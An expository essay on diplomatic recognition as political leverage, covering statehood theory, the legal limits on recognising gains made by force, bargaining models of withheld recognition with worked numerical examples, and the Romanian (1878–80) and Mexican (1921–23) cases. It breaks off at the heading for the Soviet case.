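# Diplomatic recognition as leverage: what conditions and refusals have achieved

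## What recognition is and what can be withheld

Diplomatic recognition is the act by which one state accepts that another entity is a state, or that a particular authority is a state's government. Each existing state decides for itself whether to grant recognition, refuse it or ask for something in return; no world body issues it. Governments have used that choice to extract promises, protest against conquest and discourage coups. The hard cases are those where the authority asking for recognition already has de facto control, meaning that it rules the territory and the people, whatever its legal standing, and can continue without anybody's approval.

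Recognition can refer to two different acts. One is recognising a state, which means accepting that an entity has the rights and duties of a state. Somaliland has run its own affairs since it broke away from Somalia in 1991, but no member of the United Nations recognised it for more than thirty years. Israel became the first in December 2025, and the African Union criticised the decision, according to the Lieber Institute's *Statehood in Conflict Classification* (2026).

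Recognising a government means accepting that the state exists and deciding who may act for it. In 2011 the dispute over Libya was about whether Muammar Gaddafi or the rebels' National Transitional Council spoke for the state, whose existence nobody doubted. *High Stakes and Low Bars* (Landau-Wells, 2018) sets out the sequence of events. Italy recognised the council on 4 April, while Gaddafi was still in Tripoli. Thirty countries followed in the last days of August, as rebel forces took the capital, and on 16 September the council received Libya's seat at the UN.

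Governments also mean different things by "recognition". Hasar (2025), in *Recognition of Governments and the Prohibition of Intervention*, points out that some use it for a legal judgement about who governs, some for a willingness to exchange diplomats, and some for little more than moral support. When more than fifty states recognised the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president in 2019, many of the European ones accepted his envoys only as his personal representatives, whereas the United States and Costa Rica gave his appointees Venezuela's diplomatic buildings. Beechert (2025), in *The Law and Politics of International Recognition*, attributes the uncertainty about the consequences of recognition to this lack of an agreed meaning. Judging recognition as leverage therefore requires examining what the recognised party actually received, not just what was announced.

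### When an entity counts as a state

The usual test of statehood comes from the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), under which a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Sixteen countries, all in the Americas, have ratified the convention, but its criteria have long been used more widely. Ryngaert and Sobrie (2011), in *Recognition of States*, describe them as the starting point that states accept, though flexible enough to leave each state plenty of discretion.

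Under the declaratory theory, which most courts and scholars now favour, an entity that passes these factual tests is a state, and recognition merely confirms it. Article 3 of the convention is declaratory, since it provides that a state's political existence does not depend on recognition by other states. Under the constitutive theory, an entity becomes a state only when other states recognise it.

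Both theories have awkward consequences. If recognition creates states, somebody has to say how many recognitions are enough, and an entity can be a state for one government and not for another. If facts alone create states, it should not matter how the facts came about, yet governments refuse to recognise entities that arose from aggression, even when they have a population, a territory and a working administration. Ryngaert and Sobrie give the example of Israel, which some Arab states refused to recognise while holding it responsible for violations of international law, a position that makes little sense on either theory.

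On a middle position, recognition is a political act that makes an existing entity more effective abroad. It creates state-to-state relations with the recogniser without conferring statehood. This version fits the practice best. Under a pure declaratory theory, a refusal would deprive the target only of relations with the refusing state, while under a pure constitutive theory it would deny the target's existence as a state. If recognition instead adds to effectiveness by degrees, the harm from a refusal grows with the number of states that join it and with what they control, such as bank deposits, courts and votes in international bodies.

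### A free choice, with one firm limit

Most lawyers regard granting recognition as largely discretionary. The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht complained in 1947 that most writers treated the recognition of states as policy rather than law. Rich (1993), in *Recognition of States*, thought that description was truer than ever after Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union collapsed, when the European Community's 1991 guidelines made recognition subject to "political realities". States have the same discretion over recognizing governments. Anderson (2025), in *Recognition, between Domestic and International Law*, explains that states broadly agree that a regime in effective control is entitled to be treated as the government, but each state still decides for itself whether to recognize it formally and whether to have diplomatic and treaty relations with it.

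Pavlopoulos (2025), in *Identifying Governments in International Law*, defends objective criteria for who counts as a government, and Hasar agrees that a government's identity does not depend on other states' opinions of it. Their argument bears on what a refusing state still owes the regime, but it does not require that state to send an ambassador.

In practice, states use their discretion over which governments to recognise less than they could. Landau-Wells traced sixty-one civil wars fought between 1945 and 2014 for control of a whole state and found that other states generally recognised whoever held the capital. Exceptions were rare, and most were American refusals to recognise communist governments during the Cold War. A state that refuses to recognise the government holding the capital is therefore usually going against the normal practice of other states.

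Under Article 6 of the Montevideo Convention, recognition is "unconditional and irrevocable". States have plainly not felt bound to grant it unconditionally. Irrevocability makes it difficult to exchange recognition for promises, because one state grants recognition in full at the start and the other fulfills its promises later. States do sometimes withdraw recognition, which is called derecognition, as the United States did with the government in Taiwan shortly before Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979.

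The main legal limit on discretion is that states must not recognise gains made by force. The American Secretary of State Henry Stimson gave this principle its best-known early form during the Manchurian crisis of 1931–32, and Article 11 of the Montevideo Convention contains a version of it. The modern wording is in Article 41 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, reproduced with commentary in the United Nations' *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter*. Article 41 bars states from recognising as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of the most basic rules, such as the ban on aggression, and from helping to maintain it. The International Court of Justice (2024) applied such a duty to all states in its advisory opinion on Israel's presence in the Occupied Palestinian Territory.

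According to the commentary, even the injured state cannot cancel the duty by giving in, because the breach concerns the international community as a whole. If a conqueror forces its victim to sign away a province, other states must still refuse to recognise the transfer. But because governments must never recognise an annexation, they cannot honestly offer recognition in return for, say, better treatment of the inhabitants.

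The commentary includes one exception, taken from the court's opinion on Namibia, which South Africa was then occupying illegally. Other states were to treat South Africa's official acts there as invalid, except for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring those would only harm the inhabitants.

### What recognition opens, and the ways round it

*Recognition Rules* (Cole, Hachem and Hathaway, 2025) lists seven rights and responsibilities that come with recognition as a government. The value of each to a regime depends on whether the regime can get the same thing without recognition.

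To join the UN, a new state needs the Security Council's recommendation and a vote of the General Assembly. When rivals claim an existing seat, a nine-member Credentials Committee advises the Assembly on whose credentials to accept. Ahlborn (2025) stresses in *Between Idealism and Pragmatism* that a delegation does not recognise a claimant by backing its credentials. The Assembly can also defer the decision, which leaves the previous occupant in place. Myanmar's exiled National Unity Government kept the seat this way after the army's coup of 2021. Nothing substitutes for the seat, but the junta still gained access to other UN bodies. The International Court of Justice let it take over Myanmar's defence in a genocide case, and the Human Rights Council let its representative speak.

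State money held abroad is much harder to replace. Countries that recognised the Libyan council transferred billions of dollars in frozen Libyan assets to it while the fighting continued, and the United States and Britain gave Guaidó control of Venezuelan funds in their jurisdictions. Even a regime in full control of its country has no comparable way to reach a deposit in New York. The United States can also withhold the money without recognising a rival. Anderson recounts that in 2022 the Biden administration authorised two former Afghan officials to move central bank assets into a private trust, although it recognised no government of Afghanistan.

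Borrowing falls somewhere in between. The World Bank lends only to the sovereign governments of its member countries, though it has published procedures for engaging with de facto governments. Large lenders and mining companies prefer a counterparty whose signature will bind the state in court. Rebel groups occasionally sell rights to resources in advance, but Landau-Wells describes such deals as relatively rare. A regime may also have a patron, an outside state whose support offsets the disadvantages of non-recognition and which can lend when commercial lenders will not.

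Treaties and day-to-day diplomacy are the easiest things to get without formal recognition. Hasar notes that some states that explicitly refuse to recognise the Taliban have signed bilateral agreements and established formal diplomatic relations with it. Under the Taiwan Relations Act, American laws still apply to Taiwan as they did before derecognition. Trade, talks, aid and consular contact are forms of engagement without recognition, and each instance makes formal recognition worth a little less to the regime.

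American courts deny unrecognised regimes some legal rights but not all. Judges traditionally bar such a regime from suing in its own name, but they have often allowed suits by a separate state agency or by a private party to whom the regime has transferred its claim. They also uphold its ordinary local acts, following Supreme Court rulings after the Civil War on contracts, property and family matters in the defeated Confederate states. Unrecognised leaders fare worse when they claim immunity from prosecution. American prosecutors indicted Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on the view that he had no head-of-state immunity because Washington did not recognise him as president.

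A recognised government can also receive arms openly, often on a larger scale than covert supply allows, and invite foreign troops. Just Security's *Should the Rebels be Recognized as the New Government of Syria?* cites Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition intervened in 2015 with the "consent" of a president who had lost control of the country and fled the capital. An invitation is a weaker legal basis for intervention when the government issuing it controls no territory. In 1989 the United States recognised Guillermo Endara's government in Panama, which supported a US invasion, but the United States still based its legal case on self-defence. The State Department's legal adviser later explained that consent alone would have been enough only if Endara had controlled Panamanian territory. A regime without recognition can still get weapons, either covertly or from a patron that does not care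 whether it is recognised.

Hasar sorts these benefits by whether a refusing state may lawfully withhold them. It may withhold embassies, treaties and the right to bring lawsuits without wronging the regime. State property abroad, immunity, control of diplomatic premises and the power to decide whether foreign troops may stay belong to the target state by right, so denying them to the government that actually controls it is likely to be unlawful intervention. On this view, a refusing state may attach conditions as long as the harm it threatens is not serious enough to impair the target's freedom to decide.

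If Hasar is right, the law lets states freely withhold mostly what a regime can do without or find elsewhere, while the things that would put the most pressure on it are the ones they owe it. States do withhold those too, as the Afghan and Venezuelan funds show. When a regime then makes a concession, it is hard to tell whether it wanted recognition or its money. Sanctions raise the same difficulty, since a state can impose or lift them without any decision about recognition.

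### States that never recognise governments

Several countries say they have given up part of this tool by recognising only states and never governments. *The Murky State Practice on Recognition of Governments* (Islam, 2022) lists announcements of this policy by Switzerland (1945), France and Belgium (1965), Britain (1980) and Australia (1988), among others. The United States moved towards the same policy in the 1970s. Britain said the public kept mistaking recognition for approval, which was embarrassing when the new regime had a bad human rights record. Mexico's foreign minister Genaro Estrada had gone further in 1930, calling the practice of recognising governments insulting because it meant passing judgement on another nation's internal affairs. He reserved Mexico's right to maintain or withdraw its diplomats as it saw fit.

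A state that recognises no governments still chooses where to keep an embassy and whom to aid, so it keeps most of its practical influence but gives up the chance to judge them publicly. Islam objects that it also loses an option it may want when soldiers overthrow an elected government. After the coup in Myanmar, the G7 foreign ministers expressed solidarity with the National Unity Government but did not recognise it.

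Even when states stop recognising governments, judges may still have to decide who governs. An English court had to decide whether Sierra Leone's military junta or the government it had ousted controlled a state-owned company. It found for the ousted government, partly because the junta did not hold the whole country and partly because Britain and others favoured the junta's rival. States also don't always keep to the policy of not recognising governments. France and Britain both recognised the Libyan council in 2011.

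### Three aims, and what happens without a deal

Whether a refusal worked depends on its aim. One aim is to obtain a concession, such as protection for a minority or payment of a debt, in exchange for recognition. The refusal succeeds if the target makes the concession, would not have made it otherwise, and keeps to it after being recognised.

A state may also refuse recognition to reverse a gain, for example to get an army out of a province or a junta out of power. In such cases it does not want to recognise the new situation on any terms, and the refusal succeeds only if that situation is undone.

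The third is to uphold a rule. In 1907 five Central American states agreed not to recognise any government that came to power among them by coup or revolution until freely elected representatives had reorganised the country. Such a pledge can succeed without dislodging a particular general if it discourages the next one or preserves the ousted side's legal claim. This kind of success is much harder to observe, so it is easy to claim for a refusal that has achieved nothing else.

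The aims can also conflict, because a government seeking a concession has to convince the target that recognition will follow, but a government upholding a rule has to convince everyone watching that it won't trade recognition for concessions.

For the first aim in particular, much depends on what bargaining theorists call the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they never reach a deal. A regime in de facto control still has its territory, taxes and army, plus whatever it can get through informal channels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ruling without recognition is worth 80 to it and ruling with recognition is worth 100. It will then give up at most 20 for recognition. If it is asked to share power with its rivals and thinks it would lose 30 by doing so, it will refuse however long the other side waits. If a patron provides 15 of the missing 20, the regime will give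 up no more than 5.

The refusing state also has a disagreement point. Without a deal, it upholds its principles and keeps the deposits frozen, but it has no embassy in the country and cannot easily get the regime's help with prisoners, refugees or armed groups on the border. The more it needs that help, the more it loses by refusing recognition.

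## Formal models of withheld recognition

A regime in de facto control has reason to meet the conditions for recognition only if recognition would add more than the regime would lose by complying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that full recognition is worth 10 to the regime, that engagement without recognition already gives it 7, and that it would lose 5 by complying. Recognition would add only 3, so the regime refuses. If R is the value of recognition, E the value of engagement without it and C the loss from complying, the regime accepts only when R − E > C.

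The recogniser can try to get the regime to comply by changing any one of the three numbers. It can raise R above 12, for instance by adding frozen deposits or a loan to the offer, although the regime would then be complying largely for the money. It can push E below 5 by cutting trade, aid and consular contact, but other governments have to join in, and a single generous patron can keep E at 7 after everyone else has left. Or it can bring C below 3 by asking for less, since a regime that would never share power with its rivals might still release some prisoners.

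The reward has to depend on compliance, whatever the numbers are. *Statehood Without Capacity* (Spruk 2026) models a would-be state with two rival elite blocs. Each bloc chooses whether to merge its forces and finances into one government, and if either refuses, the territory stays divided. Division lets both blocs keep their patronage and local command. If division also attracts foreign aid, E rises and each bloc has even less reason to merge.

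Spruk also concludes that recognition weakens the incentive to reform when it depends little on how well the territory is governed. His equations support a milder claim. Recognition granted whether or not the blocs merge adds the same amount to a bloc's payoff in both cases, so it gives them no new reason to stay divided. But foreign governments can no longer offer it as a reward for merging.

### Two commitment problems

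The calculation so far assumes that both sides keep their promises, but the regime may break its promise once it has recognition. If it agreed to protect a minority, that burden continues every year after the embassies have opened. It will keep its word only if it expects to lose more by breaking it, and the recogniser may have little left to take away. Recognition is irrevocable under the Montevideo Convention, and even where governments ignore that rule, losing one embassy matters little to a regime that keeps the others. A careful recogniser can release money in stages, but formal recognition is harder to grant that way.

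The recogniser may take the concession and ask for another. Suppose it lowers C to 2. Recognition still adds 3, so a regime that trusts the offer accepts. Suppose instead that the regime believes recognition will follow with probability q, and that otherwise it will lose 2 by conceding and gain nothing on its original 7. It accepts only if 3q > 2, which means it must think the chance of recognition is better than two in three. At even odds, it rejects the offer, even if the offer is sincere and accepting would leave it better off.

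Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that power makes this problem worse. A strong state's threats are easier to believe, but it is also easier to believe that it will make further demands. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to consider a hypothetical crisis in which China demands that the United States recognise its sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. Some respondents read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others read that it had since pressed Vietnam for more. Those who read that China had kept the deal were about 13% less willing to resist the new demand, although they found its threat no less credible.

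When respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, they believed its threats more and its assurances less, and on balance they were more willing to give in. The respondents were members of the public reacting to a threat of force, so the 13% can't be used to predict how a junta would treat an offer of recognition. The experiment does isolate how much it helps a threatening state to have stopped at one demand before.

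In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) estimates that strong states' coercive demands succeed about a third of the time, and attributes many of the failures to the target's fear that it will suffer even if it complies. Before Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003, he sought and received assurances that Washington would not press for his removal. Eight years later the United States intervened against him, and any ruler weighing a similar bargain can look to that precedent.

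Pauly's earlier thesis, *Stop or I'll Shoot, Comply and I Won't*, proposes as one remedy keeping demands separate, so that the target knows which concession will end which penalty. This is difficult with recognition because governments usually withhold it together with deposits, loans and sanctions relief, often for several reasons at once. A regime that satisfies one complaint cannot be sure which of these benefits it has earned.

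Making recognition easier to withdraw would help the recogniser deal with broken promises by the regime, but it would also let the recogniser demand further concessions at any time. *Statehood for Sale* (Mariottini de Oliveira 2023) describes how some small states practise "rental recognition", bargaining over recognition they have already given, and compares the recognised entity's position to a hostage's. *The Diplomacy of State Derecognition* also treats withdrawal as a strategic move, which the parent state uses to isolate a breakaway territory and compel it to comply. A regime should therefore concede less for recognition that is easier to withdraw.

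### A model with a patron

In *Unrecognized States*, Buzard, Graham and Horne (2016) ask how a territory can remain unrecognised for decades when this harms everyone involved. Their model has four players. The secessionists control the territory and want recognised independence. Their patron also prefers independence. The home state, from which the secessionists broke away, wants the territory back, and the "international community", meaning other governments acting together, prefers reunification.

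The article appeared in a journal in 2017 with the same abstract as the 2016 draft. A follow-up chapter draft, *Unrecognized States: Theory and Cases* (2017), has the same conditions and propositions and cites the published article for the proofs, so there is no sign that the results changed before publication.

The game runs over an unlimited number of periods, and each period has the same order of events:

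1. The secessionists' payoff from remaining unrecognised falls by μ, which stands for the trade, aid and investment they lose.
2. The patron decides how much to spend.
3. The international community sees what the patron has done and decides how much to spend.
4. The secessionists and the home state simultaneously choose to fight, keep the status quo or cede.

If both sides keep the status quo, the game continues for another period. If one cedes and the other does not, the game ends, and the side that ceded receives a low payoff in every later period. If either fights and neither cedes, a war settles the dispute. Each side has some probability of winning, and the war lowers its payoff by a fixed amount whether it wins or loses. If both cede at once, they withdraw their concessions and the status quo continues.

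Outsiders influence the outcome by changing these payoffs. The patron can make life without recognition more comfortable for the secessionists, and the international community can make ceding more attractive, for example with aid after reunification. A payment raises the payoff in all later periods as well. Without help, the secessionists' status quo payoff is μ lower in the first period, 2μ lower in the second and so on.

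Four more parameters represent the outsiders' payoffs. The patron loses α in every period after reunification and gains λ in every period after recognised independence. The international community gains β from reunification and loses ν from independence. Everyone discounts the future by a factor δ, so a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth δ now, and 1 per period forever is worth 1/(1 − δ).

Buzard and colleagues give seven conditions under which permanent unrecognised statehood is an equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing course. With some of them combined, they are:

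- At the outset, the secessionists and the home state both prefer the status quo to ceding and to war.
- The secessionists prefer ceding to war, or else the patron dislikes the prospect of war enough to pay μ every period to avoid it.
- The patron is more anxious to avoid reunification than the international community is to achieve it: α/(1 − δ) ≥ β/(1 − δ) + μ.
- The international community is more anxious to avoid independence than the patron is to achieve it: νp ≥ λp + μ + β, where p is the secessionists' chance of winning a war.
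- The patron can afford an opening payment of β/(1 − δ) minus the secessionists' existing preference for the status quo over ceding, and then μ in every later period.

The patron wants independence for the territory it backs but knows that the international community would commit enough resources to prevent it. The international community wants reunification, but the patron has already made that require more resources than the international community is willing to commit. Each side will commit more to blocking the outcome it fears than the other will commit to achieving it, so the result is a stalemate that neither wanted.

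The conditions guarantee that this equilibrium exists, but at least one other always exists too, so the players may not end up in this one. For example, secessionists who would rather cede than fight will cede if they become convinced that the home state is about to attack. An unrecognised state can therefore collapse because expectations change, even if recognition is worth as much as before.

### A worked example

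Let δ = 0.9, so that a payoff of 1 per period forever is worth 10 today. Let β = 2, α = 4 and μ = 1, and let the secessionists' payoff from the status quo initially be 15 higher than their payoff from ceding.

Without a patron, the losses from non-recognition reduce that gap to 14 in the first period. The international community can make ceding the better choice for the secessionists by spending just over 14 on the terms of reunification. Reunification is worth 2 × 10 = 20 to it, so it gains from doing this. It could also wait a few periods, because the amount needed falls by 1 each time. If it spent nothing, the gap would close after fifteen periods and the secessionists would then cede anyway. Non-recognition can therefore work on its own, provided that nobody makes up the losses and the secessionists do not prefer to fight.

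A patron changes this by moving first. It pays 6 at once, which widens the gap from 14 to 20. The international community would now have to spend just over 20 for an outcome it values at 20, so it spends nothing, even if it is far richer than the patron. In the next period the gap falls to 19, and the patron pays 1 to restore it, as it does in every later period. Together, these payments are worth 6 + 9 = 15 today, less than the 40 the patron would lose from reunification.

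For the result to hold, either the secessionists must still expect war to be worse than ceding, or the patron must dislike the prospect of war enough to keep paying to prevent it. The secessionists and the home state must both initially prefer the status quo to war, and outsiders must care enough to block independence. If the secessionists would win a war half the time and the patron values independence at 2 per period, this last condition requires ν to be at least 8, four times the value the international community puts on reunification. Governments that fear separatists at home may feel that strongly, but the assumption is demanding. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a stalemate can arise even when some of them fail.

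In the example, non-recognition costs the secessionists 1 per period, and the patron reimburses them. The refusal therefore fails to win concessions from the secessionists and only imposes a modest cost on the patron. Governments that withhold recognition mainly to discourage other secessions might accept that outcome.

### Sanctions and better offers

Governments often respond to such a stalemate with sanctions. In the model, sanctions further lower the secessionists' status quo payoff, as μ does. If they take another 2 per period in the example, the patron's regular payment rises from 1 to 3. The patron keeps paying because it would lose 4 per period through reunification. It would do better to give up only if the sanctions took more than 3.

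Even then the secessionists may not cede. Sanctions worsen the status quo, which makes both ceding and fighting more attractive by comparison. They bring about peaceful reunification only if the patron cannot or will not make up the loss, it cannot or will not fund a war instead, and the secessionists prefer ceding to fighting. While the patron could preserve the stalemate, it had reason to avoid a war that would put the stalemate at risk. Once it expects reunification anyway, it may prefer to back a war with even a poor chance of victory.

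Sanctions can also weaken the secessionists' army, which gives the home state a reason to attack. Buzard and colleagues prove that the more military damage sanctions do, the wider the range of situations in which the home state starts a war. Their example is Tamil Eelam, the territory in northern Sri Lanka that the Tamil Tigers ran from 1987 to 2009. The European Union, Canada and others listed the Tigers as terrorists in 2006, which tightened existing restrictions and weakened the group militarily. Sri Lanka ended the ceasefire in January 2008 and destroyed the Tigers the following year. Buzard and colleagues acknowledge that much else was happening in the war, so the case doesn't show how much the sanctions contributed.

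They conclude that sanctions mainly widen the conditions for war. The proofs show that sanctions can turn a stalemate into a war, but not that this is their main effect. The military damage that tempts the home state to attack also makes fighting less attractive to the secessionists, so they would rather cede in more cases. Which effect is larger depends on values that the model doesn't specify. The warning also applies to non-recognition, because both policies affect the same payoff. A government that makes isolation more painful cannot choose whether the target responds by negotiating or by fighting.

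Buzard and colleagues prefer to improve the terms of ceding, because that makes a settlement more attractive without also making war more attractive. The offer still has to exceed what the patron is willing to pay to prevent reunification. In the example, the international community would have to value reunification at 4.5 per period instead of 2 before the patron gave up. At that level, the patron would need to pay 31 at once and 1 per period afterwards. Those payments have a present value of 40, equal to the patron's loss from reunification. Positive inducements are safer than sanctions, but for outsiders with only a mild interest in the dispute they are no more likely to succeed.

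An outside guarantee may cost outsiders less than aid, because the home state supplies the concession and they only have to make it believable. Gagauzia, a small region that became independent in practice as the Soviet Union collapsed, shows why a guarantee might be worth having. In 1994 it agreed to rejoin Moldova in return for autonomy. When its governor tried to use the promised powers in 1999, the Moldovan government resisted, and by 2002 it had forced him out. It also jailed several other Gagauz politicians. Moldova wrote the region's autonomy into its constitution in 2003 but continued to interfere in regional elections. The Gagauz leaders had given up their separate rule first, which left them little leverage to hold Moldova to its side of the bargain.

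The 2017 chapter reports that leaders in Transnistria, another breakaway region of Moldova, became wary of reunification after seeing what happened to Gagauzia. It also describes Georgia's 2004 offer to guarantee ethnic Abkhaz a majority in Abkhazia's regional parliament even if displaced Georgians came home. The Abkhaz already dominated the region's government, so the offer would have left them worse off even if Georgia kept it, and returning Georgians might have demanded a fairer system.

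Outside guarantors have a mixed record. In Western Sahara, a referendum that the UN had called for decades earlier never took place. But the UN and others helped ensure that Sudan held the promised referendum on southern independence and respected the result. Sudan was weak compared with the states enforcing the deal, and the atrocities of its civil war had made those states willing to spend heavily on enforcement. Buzard and colleagues expect a bargain involving Georgia and Russia to be much harder to enforce.

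It may be easier to get the patron to withdraw its support. In 1987 India signed an accord with Sri Lanka and largely stopped supporting the Tamil secessionists, because regional stability had come to matter more to it than the sympathies of its Tamil voters. NATO used sanctions and force to make Serbia abandon the Serb breakaway territories in Bosnia and Croatia. This lowers α, or the patron's ability to pay, and leaves the secessionists to cope with non-recognition alone. After patrons withdrew, however, the home state usually retook the territory by force.

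### Where the model fits badly

Governments make their own decisions about recognition rather than acting as one international community. According to Coggins (2024), a new country needs recognition from an overwhelming majority of existing states, especially the powerful ones, yet outside decolonisation international law gives those states little guidance on when to grant it. Coggins and Kala (2016), in *The economics of state emergence and collapse*, compare existing states to a few dominant firms deciding which new competitors to let into their market. States might reach the same decision because their interests coincide, because powerful states push weaker ones, or because each benefits from doing what the others do. Coggins and Kala propose these explanations for research and do not test them, but each has different consequences for leverage. If governments are mostly following one another,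 a refusal can appear firm for years and then collapse when one major power recognises the new country.

Treating them as one player also leaves out the question of who contributes. In the worked example, reunification is worth 20 to the international community as a whole. If ten governments share that value equally, reunification is worth 2 to each, so none would spend 14 on it alone. They would need to agree on shares, and each would do best if the others contributed. The model therefore probably overstates how easily outsiders could buy a settlement, even where there is no patron.

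The patron and the secessionists may also disagree, though the model treats their interests as aligned throughout. *'No longer what you used to be'* (Caspersen and Gueudet, 2024) compares how two breakaway territories responded to crises in their relations with their patrons. A patron that funds a territory may want obedience in return, and a client that resents this could become more interested in an offer from elsewhere.

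All four players also know one another's payoffs, so none of them would spend money on an offer that was bound to fail. Yet the European Union put effort into reunifying Cyprus and did not succeed. Buzard and colleagues suggest that outsiders may have misjudged what the Turkish Cypriot side stood to gain. A recogniser can easily make the same mistake in the compliance calculation. If it puts E at 5 when the regime is really getting 7, it will believe that recognition adds 5 and that a demand that would lower the regime's payoff by 4 is reasonable. Recognition adds only 3, so the regime refuses. The recogniser may then read the refusal as stubbornness and wait for the regime to change its mind, though the regime has no reason to.

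Buzard and colleagues also treat the territory's status as indivisible, so that it is either sovereign or subordinate to the home state. Coggins writes more cautiously that leaders "deem" their territories indivisible, which leaves open that they could change their minds. Trade offices, accepted travel documents and internationally guaranteed autonomy lie between the two extremes and allow bargains that the model excludes. They also raise E, which leaves the recogniser less to bargain with.

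The model's largest gap is that foreign governments never offer to recognise the secessionists in exchange for a concession. Only the home state can grant recognition, and the other governments bargain with money while non-recognition continues. An unrecognised government that already holds the whole country has no equivalent of the home state. The argument about patrons still applies to such a regime, since outside support can replace what non-recognition takes away. But the model cannot predict what the regime would concede for recognition by foreign governments. That depends on R, E and C and on whether the regime believes the offer.

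## Recognition exchanged for promises: Romania, Mexico and the Soviet Union

Romania's leaders in 1878, President Álvaro Obregón of Mexico in 1921 and the Soviet government in 1933 all had de facto control when foreign governments asked them for promises in exchange for recognition. All three eventually gained recognition, Romania as a state and the other two as new governments of long-established states.

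### Romania, 1878–80

The Congress of Berlin met in June 1878 to revise the peace terms that Russia had imposed on the Ottoman Empire. Fink's *Defending the Rights of Others* describes how the great powers agreed there to independence for Romania, Serbia and Montenegro, but attached conditions on religious freedom and civil rights. They worried most about Romania, where the law treated even native-born Jews as foreigners. Scurtu's *The Political-Juridical statue of the Jews* notes that the country's 1866 constitution allowed only Christian foreigners to become citizens.

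The French delegate, William Waddington, proposed that the powers recognise Romania's independence only if it gave equal rights to members of every religion. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Congress of Berlin*, the British, German and Austro-Hungarian leaders fully supported him and even the Russian delegate agreed. The demand became Article 44 of the Treaty of Berlin.

The Romanians had reason to think the powers would settle for less. In 1856 France proposed equal civil and political rights for everyone in the two principalities that later became Romania. The ruling princes protested that this would ruin the country, and the powers dropped the idea. Two years later they tried again, but the resulting clause gave political rights to Christians and let the local legislature decide whether to extend them to anyone else. Fink calls the century's promises of this sort "largely unenforceable",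 partly because even Britain was more anxious to avoid disorder in the region than to fight for anybody's rights there.

In October 1879 Romania revised the citizenship article of its constitution to accept the principle that religion should not matter. But Sâmbrian and Sâmbrian-Toma conclude that the new article made naturalisation so difficult for Jews that Romania violated the principle in practice. Romania chose to make it difficult, since it was able to give citizenship to the Muslims of Dobrogea, a province on the Black Sea, with a single law in March 1880.

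By then Germany, France and Britain had already recognised Romania, in identical notes of 20 February 1880 that accepted the revised article as sufficient. According to the Jewish Encyclopedia's *Berlin Congress*, Italy had demanded full liberty of conscience for the Jews, but Waddington gave way on the assumption that Romania would emancipate them gradually. Full compliance would also have hurt any Romanian government politically. *The Jewish Question 'Resolved'* (Silvestru, 2012) collects newspapers, pamphlets and election speeches that show how openly politicians and journalists campaigned against the Jews in 1878 and 1879. The powers got an agreement by reducing what the regime would lose by complying, until little of their original demand remained.

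Gradual emancipation did not follow. Romania had about 270,000 Jews in the early twentieth century, 4.5% of its population, and *Great Britain, British Jews, and the international protection of Romanian Jews, 1900-1914* (Matikainen, 2006) reports that the state had still not granted them citizenship. They obtained the right to it in 1919, nearly forty years after the powers had accepted Romania's promise as sufficient. The treaties that ended the First World War forced Romania to concede it, according to Radio Romania International's *100 Years of Citizenship for Jewish Romanians* (2019).

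### Mexico, 1921–23

Obregón came to power in 1920, after Venustiano Carranza's government collapsed. American owners of Mexican farmland and oilfields feared losing them under Article 27 of the 1917 constitution, which restricted foreign ownership and reserved the country's oil and minerals for Mexico. In June 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, announced that he would not recognise Obregón until Mexico agreed to a treaty protecting property rights acquired before the constitution, as the Taranaki Daily News' *America and Mexico* (1921) reported.

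The talks deadlocked within a week. Obregón refused to sign anything before recognition and argued that the constitution barred him from making treaties that reduced citizens' rights. Ignasias, in a thesis on the dispute, finds that Obregón accepted the American claims as legitimate but wanted freedom to satisfy them in ways that Mexican politics would tolerate, because he expected any other course to bring down his government.

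Hughes had reason to insist on a treaty. On 30 August 1921 Mexico's Supreme Court decided a case in favour of the Texas Company, an American oil firm. Summerlin (1921), the senior American diplomat in Mexico City, heard indirectly from a Mexican lawyer that the court could rule the opposite way in a similar case the next day. He advised Hughes to keep pressing. He also reported that Alberto Pani, Obregón's foreign minister, had privately admitted that a treaty would help the central government resist radical laws in the Mexican states. So part of the regime may have welcomed a treaty, as long as it did not appear to be a condition of recognition.

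Hughes compromised after public criticism and embarrassing incidents in 1922. Commissioners from both countries met on Bucareli Street in Mexico City from May to August 1923 and recorded Mexico's assurances in the minutes of their meetings instead of in a treaty. Mexico accepted the principle of "positive acts", which broadly let foreign companies keep holdings they had already developed. The New Zealand Herald's *The Recognition of Mexico* (1923) described this as a pledge not to apply the nationalisation of oil and minerals retroactively. The commissioners also drafted two conventions for settling financial claims.

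The two governments still disagreed over who would go first. Hughes (1923), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in Mexico (Summerlin)*, proposed a timetable to Pani. President Coolidge had approved the American commissioners' statements, and Obregón would approve the Mexican ones. Both governments would then announce the resumption of relations at the same time, and their representatives would sign the two claims conventions the following day. This would give Hughes the Mexican assurances in writing before he granted recognition, and Obregón would receive recognition before signing any treaty. The State Department announced the resumption on 31 August.

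Recognition mattered a great deal to Obregón because the lack of it had made reconstruction difficult to finance. He could not easily turn to Britain or France instead, since observers expected them to restore relations only after the United States did. When a rebellion broke out that autumn, Ignasias records, the United States gave Obregón its full backing, and by the spring of 1924 he had restored peace.

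Whether Mexico kept its promise depends on what counts as breaking it. The encyclopedia entry *Bucareli Conferences* describes the agreements as largely tentative and their results as ambiguous. Hughes had demanded a treaty in 1921, but there was still none in July 1924, when the two governments agreed to negotiate one. A later American message, printed by the US Congress, contained an appeal to Mexico's president to remove "clouds" that new legislation was casting over the two countries' friendship. Under a different president, Mexico nationalised the foreign oil companies in 1938. The oil owners had gained some years of protection, but not the permanent guarantee they wanted.

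### The Soviet Union, 1917–35

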